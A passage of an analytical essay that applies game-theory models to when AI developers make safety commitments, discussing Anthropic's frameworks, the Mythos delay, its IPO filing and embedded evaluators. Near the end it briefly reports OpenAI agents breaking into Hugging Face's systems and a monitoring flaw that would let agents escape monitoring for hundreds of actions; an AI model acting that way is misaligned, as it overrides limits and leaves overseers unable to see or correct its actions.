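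B could tell A that it would match. Farrell and Saloner discuss how far communication can solve the problem, but with these payoffs talk alone is weak evidence, because B gains if A commits, whether or not B means to follow. A free-rider would therefore make the same statement as a sincere rival. To convince A, B would have to do something that a free-rider would not find worth imitating.

The assurance game predicts a long period with no commitments, then several close together once something persuades developers that enough others will join. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) adds a reason for the bunching. If users move to a new standard gradually, incompatibility hurts early adopters disproportionately, which slows the start. But those still on the old standard become "stranded" once the others have left, and more of them can then switch than should. Likewise,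 once business customers have started to expect a framework, a developer might publish one that it does not want.

### Waiting to learn from others

Both models so far assume that a developer knows how burdensome a commitment would be. A company that has never run a safety framework is unlikely to know this. It may not know whether the tests are practical or how often they would delay a release, and it can learn some of this from a rival that commits, without committing itself.

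Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied companies deciding whether to invest during a recession. Some companies have a promising opportunity, which is a sign that conditions have improved, but each knows only whether it has one itself. The more companies have one, the better the investment is likely to turn out for all of them. A company can invest now or wait to see how many others invest. Investment by others neither raises nor lowers its return, so the only reason to wait is to learn how good the investment is likely to be.

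Suppose safety commitments are either manageable for every developer, with a payoff of 4, or a burden for every developer, with a payoff of −6, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each developer runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and only a developer whose trial went well can commit. Such a developer's expected payoff from committing is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1. Since this is positive, it would commit if it had no rivals to watch.

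With one rival, waiting becomes attractive. There is a 58% chance that the rival's trial also went well. If it did, the chance that commitments are manageable rises to 84%, and committing is worth about 2.4. If the rival's trial went badly, the two results cancel out and committing is worth −1. Suppose the rival is certain to commit this year if its trial went well. If the developer waits to see whether the rival commits, it can expect about 1.3 instead of 1, even with next year's payoffs counted at 90% of this year's.

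But if both reason this way, neither commits and neither learns anything. In equilibrium, each developer with a good trial commits in the first year with about 78% probability, which leaves its rival indifferent between committing and waiting. If neither has committed by the end of the year, each takes the other's decision to wait as bad news and never commits.

Waiting does far more damage when there are many developers to watch. With ten, by the same calculation, each developer whose trial went well has only a 14% chance of committing in the first year. Even if commitments are manageable, there is a 36% chance that nobody commits that year, in which case nobody ever does. If all ten had acted on their own trials, the chance of no commitments would have been less than 1 in 100,000. If exactly one developer commits, the value of committing rises from 1 to about 1.7 for each of the others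 whose trials went well.

Chamley and Gale proved the general version. When there are many companies, investment is negligible at first and then either surges or collapses. When the companies are also patient, they hold back until they are almost sure of a good return, so hardly any invest unprofitably. Their mistake is to pass up investments that would have been profitable. As in the war of attrition, the loss from delay cancels out what the companies hoped to gain by waiting. In both examples, a developer with a good trial can expect a payoff of 1, the same as if it had no other developer to watch.

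In this model, followers learn only that a rival has committed. A real developer can also read the rival's published framework, watch whether its releases slow down, and see which promises it later relaxes. Being able to learn more gives the developer more reason to wait. This also suggests that late frameworks would tend to be simplified copies of early ones, because followers can leave out the parts they have seen were burdensome. That prediction goes beyond Chamley and Gale's model, in which companies choose only whether to invest, not what to invest in.

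A surge of this kind could look just like the cluster in an assurance game. The two should differ when the first developer's commitment goes badly. A developer that was waiting for company would still have it, as long as the first developer did not withdraw, but one that was waiting to learn from the first developer's experience would be put off.

### What models of AI releases add

Recent work on timing in the AI industry is mostly about product releases. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each have a new AI technology that may be unsafe. Each company can release its technology in the first of two periods or hold it back for private testing, which catches an unsafe technology only some of the time. A release reveals for certain whether the technology is safe, and the company can withdraw an unsafe one. If the two technologies are similar,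 one company's release also provides evidence about whether the other's technology is safe.

A one-company version of the model illustrates how valuable such an experiment can be. Suppose a safe technology earns a profit of 1 per period and an unsafe one creates a liability of 4. With only one period, the company would release the technology if the chance that it was unsafe were below 20%. If there is a second period that counts 90% as much, and private tests catch fewer than about 47% of unsafe technologies, the company releases at any chance below 32%. It accepts the higher risk because it can profit in the second period from learning in the first whether the technology is safe.

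When there are two companies, one can learn from the other's release whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues found that competition can distort release decisions in two opposite ways, compared with what would maximise the companies' joint profit. The company that releases first keeps more than half of the market in the second period, which can push both to release too early, in a race to the bottom. But if the technologies are very similar and private testing is poor, each may wait to learn from the other's release, so that one or neither releases when both should. In the model, as the chance that a technology is unsafe rises, the problem changes from a race to the bottom to excessive waiting. When the chance is high enough, neither company would release early even if they cooperated, so competition no longer distorts their decisions.

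Some of this also applies to safety commitments. The incentive to let a rival run the experiment should be strongest among developers with similar models and customers, since one company's experience is then a good guide to another's. It should also be stronger for a developer that cannot learn much from trying out a framework internally. The advantage of releasing first helps explain why a commitment is expensive. If testing a model properly means releasing it after a rival, the lost market share is part of the cost c in the war of attrition.

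The third is an effect that Choi and colleagues call fear of missing out. When private tests are more informative than the rival's release, one company's early release makes the other more inclined to release early too. The model can then have several equilibria, including the race to the bottom. This resembles the assurance game, in which each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

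Safety commitments differ from product releases in two ways. First, a company that waits in the release model is being careful, while a developer that delays a safety commitment leaves the risk as it was. Too little early release and too little early commitment may therefore have the same cause but opposite effects on safety. Second, Choi and colleagues assume that withdrawing an unsafe product prevents further harm, whereas a developer that abandons a safety promise may lose the trust of customers and staff for years. Because a commitment is harder to undo, a developer has more reason to let a rival go first with a commitment than with a product.

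In an older model in the same tradition, from *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003), the first company to invest wins a larger share of the market, while the second learns from the first one's investment. The companies race to invest if the advantage of going first is larger, and otherwise fight a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to invest. Whether a developer waits for its rivals to commit therefore depends heavily on whether committing first would gain it anything comparable to market share.

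### Going first and giving less

The first three models treat a commitment as a yes-or-no choice, but in practice developers also choose how much to promise. Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* studies two people who contribute to a public good one after the other. The second sees what the first gave before contributing. The first mover has the advantage, unlike in the war of attrition.

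Suppose the good is shared safety research, and only the total amount, G, matters. Developer A values it at 10 × ln G and developer B at 8 × ln G, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Providing a unit reduces the contributor's payoff by 1. Acting alone, A would provide 10 units and B would provide 8, because any further unit would be worth less than 1 to the developer providing it.

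If the developers decide at the same time, A gives 10 and B gives nothing, because B has no reason to add once the total reaches 8. If A moves first, it does better by giving nothing. B then provides 8 by itself, and A gets 10 × ln 8, or about 20.8. If A gave 10, it would get only 13.0 after subtracting its contribution. A small contribution from A would not raise the total, since B would reduce its own by the same amount. The total therefore falls from 10 to 8 when A moves first. If B moves first, B gives nothing and A provides 10, as in the simultaneous case.

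Varian's general results follow this pattern. The total is the same as when both players decide at once if the player who values the good least moves first, but it may be lower if the other moves first. Both would like to go first, and the player who values the good least would win an auction for the right to do so. In the example, moving first instead of second is worth 9.8 to B and 7.8 to A.

If B would provide fewer than about 3.7 units by itself, A, the high-valuing developer, prefers to give 10 units rather than leave the work to B, even when A moves first. Uncertainty about B's plans also reduces A's contribution. An extra unit from A is useless if B would have supplied it anyway, so A counts its benefit only in cases where B would have given less.

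For AI companies, this would mean that the first to commit promises little and the second does more to make up for it. For example, a large developer might publish a framework with few specific promises and leave a more worried rival to pay for the difficult testing.

This prediction holds only if A can convince B that its low contribution is final. If B suspects that A will add more later, B will hold back too, and the two are in a war of attrition again. A safety framework is a poor way to commit to a low contribution, because companies often present the first version as provisional and promise to extend it. The prediction also requires one developer's effort to be a good substitute for another's. This is reasonable for published research but not for safeguards on a developer's own models, because B cannot make A's models harder to misuse by protecting its own.

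Experiments raise a further doubt. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, had people play Varian's game in pairs. In one version of the game, the total was lower when they contributed in sequence, as Varian had predicted, but first movers did not get the advantage he predicted. An earlier version of the paper explains that some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than would have been best for themselves. Knowing this could happen, first movers gave more than the model predicts.

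Companies may be less willing than people in a laboratory to give up money out of annoyance. But a rival's staff and managers might well refuse to make up for a competitor that they think has promised too little. A low first offer would then lead to more low offers, making the total even smaller.

### The dates each model predicts

The four models differ most clearly in what happens after the first commitment. Nearly every other developer has a reason to follow in the assurance game, but none does in the war of attrition. A developer that is waiting to learn follows only if what it learns from the first one is favorable. In Varian's model, the second developer follows with a larger contribution.

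The table shows the pattern to expect if only one model applied and there were no shared deadline, such as the Paris summit. Real developers may have several of these motives at once.

| Model | When the first developer commits | When the others commit | What later commitments look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| War of attrition | At an unpredictable time, later if the cost is higher; at once if everyone expects one particular developer to act | Never, because one volunteer is enough | There are none |
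| Assurance game | Once it is confident that rivals will match | Soon afterwards, in a sudden cluster | Similar to the first |
| Waiting to learn | After a quiet period, or never | In a surge if the first commitment is encouraging; otherwise not at all | Simplified copies, without the parts that proved expensive |
| Sequential giving | Early, because going first is an advantage | After seeing how much the first has promised | More demanding than the first, which was a low offer |

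## Why would a developer commit first?

In the war of attrition, every developer benefits from the first commitment, but only the developer that makes it bears the cost. A private gain from going first would offset that cost. In the earlier example, committing cost 4 and the average wait was 1.25 years. If going first also brought in recruits or customers worth 2, the net cost would fall to 2 and the average wait to seven months. If it brought in more than 4, both developers would rather go first, so neither would wait.

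Most of the public evidence on such gains comes from Anthropic, which published the first safety framework and has explained its reasons at length. Much of that evidence is therefore the company's account of its own conduct.

### Recruits and customers

People who can build frontier models are scarce, and some of them care how their employer handles risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he wrote, other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

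On this account, the first mover's advantage is temporary because rivals copy the practice to stop losing people. Amodei shortens the advantage further by asking recruits to explain their choice. A company that wanted only the recruits would not have asked, so the request is some evidence that he wants the practice to spread.

But Amodei did not name a practice or a rival, or say how many candidates had done as he asked. Mowshowitz (2026) also worried, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that candidates may cite a practice because Anthropic hires for cultural fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters to recruiting. Anthropic also described its mission in its share prospectus as a competitive advantage that attracts talent, according to Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, but this too is the company's own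 claim.

Customers could reward a first mover in a similar way. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model may be blamed if the model does harm, so it has a reason to prefer a developer with published safeguards. In a draft of its IPO prospectus, Anthropic wrote of building reliable and secure AI that "the market will reward it", but also told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*).

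Other customers want fewer restrictions. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has said rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. If enough customers leave for that reason, the payoff from not matching a commitment rises. In the earlier example, that change turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has published figures showing which group is larger.

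### Setting the template

The developer that writes the first framework chooses its vocabulary and structure. If later frameworks and laws use the same structure, that developer will already have hired and organised for it, while its rivals will have to adapt.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that other leading companies followed Anthropic's 2023 policy with their own versions. Most of the later frameworks have capability thresholds, as Anthropic's first one did, but this is weak evidence of copying. A policy on dangerous capabilities almost has to specify when a capability becomes dangerous, and thresholds were part of the Seoul commitments anyway.

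Some laws now require safety frameworks, and Amodei would like the next law to require embedded evaluators. Anthropic let such evaluators in in October 2026, so this requirement would add little for Anthropic, while a rival might have to start from scratch. But Amodei also proposed making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches, so this rule would constrain Anthropic more than its current promise does.

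### Heading off stricter laws

Companies may also restrain themselves so that nobody forces them to do more. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, a study of environmental policy. Their explanation relies on the high cost of campaigning for a law.

Suppose a strict AI law would be worth 10 to the public, and the campaign to pass it would cost 6. The public would gain 4 by campaigning, so it would campaign. If the companies first adopt voluntary measures worth 5 to the public, the law would add only another 5. That is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign and the law doesn't pass. The companies avoid the stricter half of the requirements, and the public is also better off, with 5 instead of 4.

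The three economists tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation and found that a greater threat led companies to reduce their releases.

The hope of preventing a law explains why an industry would act early, but it doesn't explain as easily why one company would act before the others. If one developer's restraint is enough to prevent the law, its rivals avoid it too. The developer with the most to lose from regulation may still find it worthwhile to act alone, but otherwise the companies are back in a war of attrition.

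Amodei has asked Congress for a binding law, so Anthropic's public position does not fit the motive of heading off regulation well, but a leaked document fits it better. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on 16 October 2026 that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A weak federal law that displaces stronger state laws is another way to head off regulation. After critics objected, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state laws.

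### The race to the top

Amodei calls his reason for going first a "race to the top". Commercial competition pushes developers to cut corners, but he thinks a company can also use it to make its rivals more careful. Once a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, recruits, customers and the press pressure its rivals to match it. He also expects other companies to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public to oversee AI better when developers share detailed analyses of the risks.

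The argument depends on Anthropic building powerful models itself. Vox's 2023 profile, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, describes the company's belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as writing about them. By May 2025, Anthropic was claiming its framework had already started a race to the top, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. The company also argued that the framework gave it a commercial reason to finish safeguards on time, because a late safeguard would delay a release and could lose it customers.

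Amodei acknowledged that a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but that by being ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He added in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

Mowshowitz used that footnote against Amodei, arguing that if a company can raise standards from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward. He also thinks the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards is still far too low. If so, Anthropic has encouraged everyone to build dangerous systems faster in return for inadequate safeguards. Who is right depends on how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because Anthropic competes, and how much safer they are when they arrive. Nobody has measured either.

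Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, doubted that Anthropic was following the strategy. In October 2026 he listed nine of its recent actions, including ordering huge amounts of computing power, handing a growing share of its research to Claude, and quietly changing its safety commitments. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Calvin argued that Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for the same list. Amodei replied on X on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer.

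Both lists can be accurate, since a company can give up revenue in some decisions and race in others. Calvin's comparison is still a useful test of whether Anthropic's staff would accept the company's reasons if a rival gave them.

### Committing first as a signal

A first commitment can also persuade rivals that the risk is real. Hermalin (1998) models this kind of persuasion in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, where a leader knows better than the rest of a team how much their work will achieve. The others have reason to doubt what the leader says, because the leader gains if they work harder. But they can see how hard the leader works and infer from that how much the work will achieve.

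Suppose one developer, the leader, knows whether a certain risk is serious. Its rival, the follower, thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. Committing costs each developer 3 and is worth 5 if the risk is serious and nothing if it is not. The follower's expected benefit from committing is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is less than the cost of 3, so it waits.

The leader gains 2 by committing if the risk is serious and loses 3 if it is not, so it commits only if the risk is serious. The follower can work this out, so when it sees the leader commit, it becomes certain that the risk is serious and commits too.

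Suppose the leader also benefits when its rival slows down. If this benefit is worth 2, the leader still has no reason to commit when the risk is not serious, because it would lose 3 to gain 2. If the benefit is worth 6, a false alarm that persuades the follower to slow down leaves the leader 3 better off. The leader would then commit whether or not the risk was serious, so the follower would learn nothing from its commitment. The follower would still see a 50% chance that the risk was serious and would wait, even when the leader's warning was true.

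But a leader whose false alarms never worked would stop raising them. With a benefit of 6, in equilibrium the leader raises a false alarm in two-thirds of the cases in which the risk is not serious. A follower that sees a commitment is then 60% sure that the risk is serious, so it does equally well whether or not it commits, and it follows half the time. Even a sincere leader's true warning therefore fails half the time.

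The recruits and customers a commitment attracts can weaken the signal even more. If they are worth more than 3 to the leader whatever its rival does, the leader will always commit, so the follower learns nothing from the commitment. The private gains that make a developer willing to go first therefore also make its example less convincing.

A commitment is more convincing when the leader gives up more to make it. Suppose the leader still gains 6 from slowing the follower but gives up 7 by committing. Raising a false alarm would now leave it worse off by 1, even if the follower believed it. If the risk is serious and the follower responds, the leader gains 5 + 6 − 7 = 4, so it still has a reason to commit.

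Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has suggested the opposite, telling TIME that Anthropic could have a positive effect on the industry if it showed that it could constrain itself without an economic loss. Whether a costly or a costless example is more persuasive depends on what the rival doubts. A rival that doubts whether it can afford a commitment will be encouraged by one that cost the leader little, as in the model of waiting to learn. But if the rival doubts the danger, a commitment that cost the leader nothing is little evidence that the danger is real.

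*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies similar reasoning to warnings. In the model, two competing labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Because a lab would gain if its rival slowed down, the rival may suspect it of exaggerating the danger.

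In the model, labs wait for too high a level of risk before acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap. The model also shows that a lab that discloses only its most alarming evidence can undermine trust in whatever it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. This suggests that a first mover should let outsiders check as much as possible, which is one argument for embedded evaluators.

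A follower may not commit even if everyone believes the warning. The signalling example assumes that a follower would want to commit once it was convinced of the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In that model, even a limited disaster changes little unless it leads to new incentives, such as legal liability. The disaster may speed up the race if each developer rates its own prospects above its rival's.

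### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the accusation of exaggeration publicly in October 2025. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors.

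Sacks was more specific after Amodei's second essay. In an Axios article that Ya Libnan republished, he called Amodei's proposals "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and thought them unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. For example, if the rules cost every developer $35 million a year, a start-up with $35 million in revenue would spend all of it on compliance, while Anthropic would spend 0.1% of the roughly $35 billion it took in during the twelve months to September 2026.

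The objection applies mainly to laws. A voluntary commitment burdens a start-up only if customers or legislators come to expect the same from everyone. But if the first mover hopes its commitment will become law, the gain from burdening its competitors should be counted from the start as a benefit of committing. In the signalling example, that gain would be part of the benefit from slowing the rival.

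Amodei answered some of this in his second essay. As Mowshowitz quoted it, a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and states should be free to go further in most areas. Companies that comply with the law should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would be unlikely to ask for that. The law he described would also apply only to labs at or near the frontier, which should exempt most of the small models Sacks mentioned.

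Tech Trenches was unpersuaded, arguing that a start-up trying to reach the frontier would face the same overhead as Anthropic with a fraction of the money. The blog also found that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 had repeatedly come around the time of product launches or fundraising, though it admitted it could not prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic releases models so often that many of its statements would fall near a launch by chance. The leaked draft bill is better evidence for the critics because it shows what the company was asking for in private, which differed on state laws from what Amodei wrote six weeks later.

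Semafor technology journalist Albergotti concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the dispute is a real disagreement about the technology. He quoted an essay in which Clark wrote that AI systems are more like something grown than made, and that their builders don't fully understand them. The safety commentator Liron Shapira also thought Anthropic's employees were sincere, but called the company's mission hypocritical because Anthropic benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve.

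A leader can sincerely believe its own warning and still benefit if others act on it. A rival has to judge the warning without knowing whether the belief or the benefit mattered more to the leader.

### Holding back Mythos

The most detailed account of what a developer loses by acting alone concerns Mythos, a class of Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities. Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic first had such models in February 2026 but delayed their general release until June, when stronger safeguards against cyber misuse were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", he wrote, in a passage that Constantin quoted.

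The February date and the estimate of the lost lead both come from the company. Amodei gave no dollar figure and did not say how many months of the lead were lost. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he said in November that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A four-month delay could therefore use up an entire lead. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If so, a competitor had almost caught up within about eight months of the first Mythos-class model, and Anthropic had sold such models to the general public for only about four of those months.

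Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggested in April that a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision. Days before announcing the restricted release, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with some outside tools, which a senior employee explained as a way to manage capacity. If Anthropic could not have served many more customers anyway, it gave up less by waiting. The evidence for this is circumstantial, though, and both reasons could have been true.

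A developer that delays selling a model can still use it internally to help build the next one. It loses revenue and perhaps some reputation for being ahead, but its research lead may shrink by much less than the length of the delay.

The delay was a more convincing signal than a press release because the company sacrificed something by waiting and the partners could test the model's abilities for themselves. They could not verify Amodei's claim about the size of the sacrifice, which he made in October while defending the company against a critic.

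### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic had to describe the same costs to potential investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the prospectus that a company files before selling shares to the American public. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

Anthropic warned there that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals without similar limits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quoted this warning and reported that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, which helps explain why a delay is expensive. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company also warned that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind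 competitors, and it disclosed the delay to its next model that Amodei would announce in November.

The 80% figure comes from Anthropic itself and does not measure the cost of safety. A model released four months late may still sell well for six months. The developer loses sales to any rival that releases a comparable model during the delay, so the loss depends on how close its rivals are.

Risk factors are weak evidence of the size of a cost, because lawyers include anything that might later lead to a lawsuit. They are better evidence that the company takes the possibility seriously, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Wang and Soni noted that the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic was spending on safety research. The closest public figure, also from the company, is the share of its research computing power used for safety work, which was about 6% in one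 sample week in July.

Some of the risks are political. In February 2026, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned it might lose material revenue as a result. A developer known for its views on safety is a more obvious target for officials who disagree with those views, but governments have disputes with companies for many reasons, so any losses can't be attributed to committing first alone.

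A developer known for safety can also lose that reputation. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. The first developer to commit also has to write its promises before anyone knows which ones will be practical. Obsolete reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without publishing the tests for ASL-4 that it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. A later developer could have read the 2023 text and left that promise out.

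The prospectus is also less confident than Amodei's essays about the effect on rivals. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own precautions could not fully reduce. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the document as promising embedded evaluators whatever others did, but slower development only if the whole industry slowed down. He also thought that Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company has reason to play down such sacrifices when selling shares and to emphasise them when answering a safety advocate.

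## How do rivals respond when one developer commits first?

Amodei's race to the top works only if rivals respond to the first developer's commitment. A rival can endorse the idea without promising anything, promise to do the same, or do it, and only the last changes how it builds models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks in the months after Anthropic did. In September 2026, OpenAI promised within hours to match Anthropic's offer to embedded evaluators, then took two months to announce something narrower. In both cases, it is fairly clear that Anthropic moved first, but much harder to tell whether its rivals acted because of that.

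### Was Anthropic's 2023 framework copied?

Obsolete, among others, claims that leading companies "followed suit" after Anthropic published its policy. The order of publication fits that claim, but it would be the same if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were all responding to the same outside pressure and Anthropic was the quickest.

Some of that pressure came from METR, then called ARC Evals, which had developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy and was urging several developers to adopt one. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited the group with originating the approach. ARC Evals published a general case for such policies a week later. OpenAI could therefore have got the idea from ARC Evals, as Anthropic did.

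Before its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government also pressed leading companies to publish their safety policies, and it recommended "responsible capability scaling" among other practices. OpenAI said on 26 October, six days before the summit, that it was developing its Preparedness Framework. A company about to face ministers and the press has reason to announce something, whether or not a rival has already published.

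Nor is it public when OpenAI decided to write a framework, so the work may have begun before Anthropic published.

OpenAI's framework differs enough from Anthropic's to suggest that OpenAI borrowed at most the general idea. Anthropic gave each model one overall safety level, while OpenAI rated models from low to critical in each of four areas of risk, such as cybersecurity. Google DeepMind wrote in 2024 that the wider discussion of responsible capability scaling had informed its framework. By then that discussion included both rivals' frameworks, ARC Evals' proposal and the British guidance, so Google DeepMind may have been following its rivals or drawing on the other two sources.

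The British government had also approached Meta, which could read the same documents, but Meta published no framework until a week before the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. Neither Anthropic's example nor the Bletchley summit was enough to make every large developer publish quickly. Anthropic probably did make it easier for OpenAI to do so, by showing that a company selling frontier models could put such a policy in writing. Public documents don't show how much sooner, if at all, OpenAI published its framework as a result.

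### Nine hours in September 2026

The timeline of the 2026 episode is much better documented. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, coordination among developers in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports what Altman said about evaluators.

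| 12 September, Eastern time | Who | What he wrote | What it committed his company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | Anthropic is "unilaterally committing to this step now" | "Ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators |
| 11 a.m. | Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| 12.30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | On evaluators, which he called a "great idea", OpenAI would follow suit |
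| 7 p.m. | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "The details need working through, but the direction is correct" | Nothing specific |

Only Altman made a promise in his reply that he could later break. Musk agreed with an essay, which does not oblige his company to give outsiders access. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, approved the direction but did not commit to anything more.

Amodei had also said that the evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. According to ABC News, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. These details give outsiders a fairly detailed standard for judging anyone who promised to do the same.

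### Did Amodei's promise cause Altman's?

Altman named Amodei and replied within two and a half hours, so he almost certainly made his promise that day because of the essay. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have acted without it.

OpenAI had already tried embedded evaluation that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise from 21 July to 11 August in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to work inside the company. They examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

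Other pressures had been building on OpenAI. In July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and outside researchers had spent six days at OpenAI investigating. By September members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections. In an interview recorded the day before Amodei's essay came out, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Unless he had seen the essay in advance, that decision was not a response to it.

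OpenAI's summer pilot had much tighter terms than Amodei proposed. Company staff accompanied the researchers, who used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. What OpenAI would have offered next without Amodei's essay is unknown, but a reasonable guess is a somewhat looser version of this pilot, which is also a fair description of what it announced in November.

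### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic took 33 days to give METR the access it had promised. On 15 October, it announced that six METR researchers had started work. Under the terms described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Except for excluded categories such as customer data, Anthropic employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

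Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought a significant say over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. Its public promise of employee-like access may have made it harder to insist on approving reports, though the same promise had less of this effect on OpenAI.

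Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators. METR was the only evaluator to receive the highest, which is employee-like access. Evaluators in the middle tier do not have this access but can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, which reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but it chose METR itself, whereas regulators choose the examiners who work inside banks.

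The first published result is better evidence that Anthropic is keeping its commitment than the terms are. WPXI reported that on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The finding worried safety researchers and came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares started trading, so Anthropic probably would not have chosen to publicise it then. It also gave rivals an idea of how real access could hurt them.

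### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is dated 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise and 32 days after Anthropic's announcement. It covers four organisations with different tasks.

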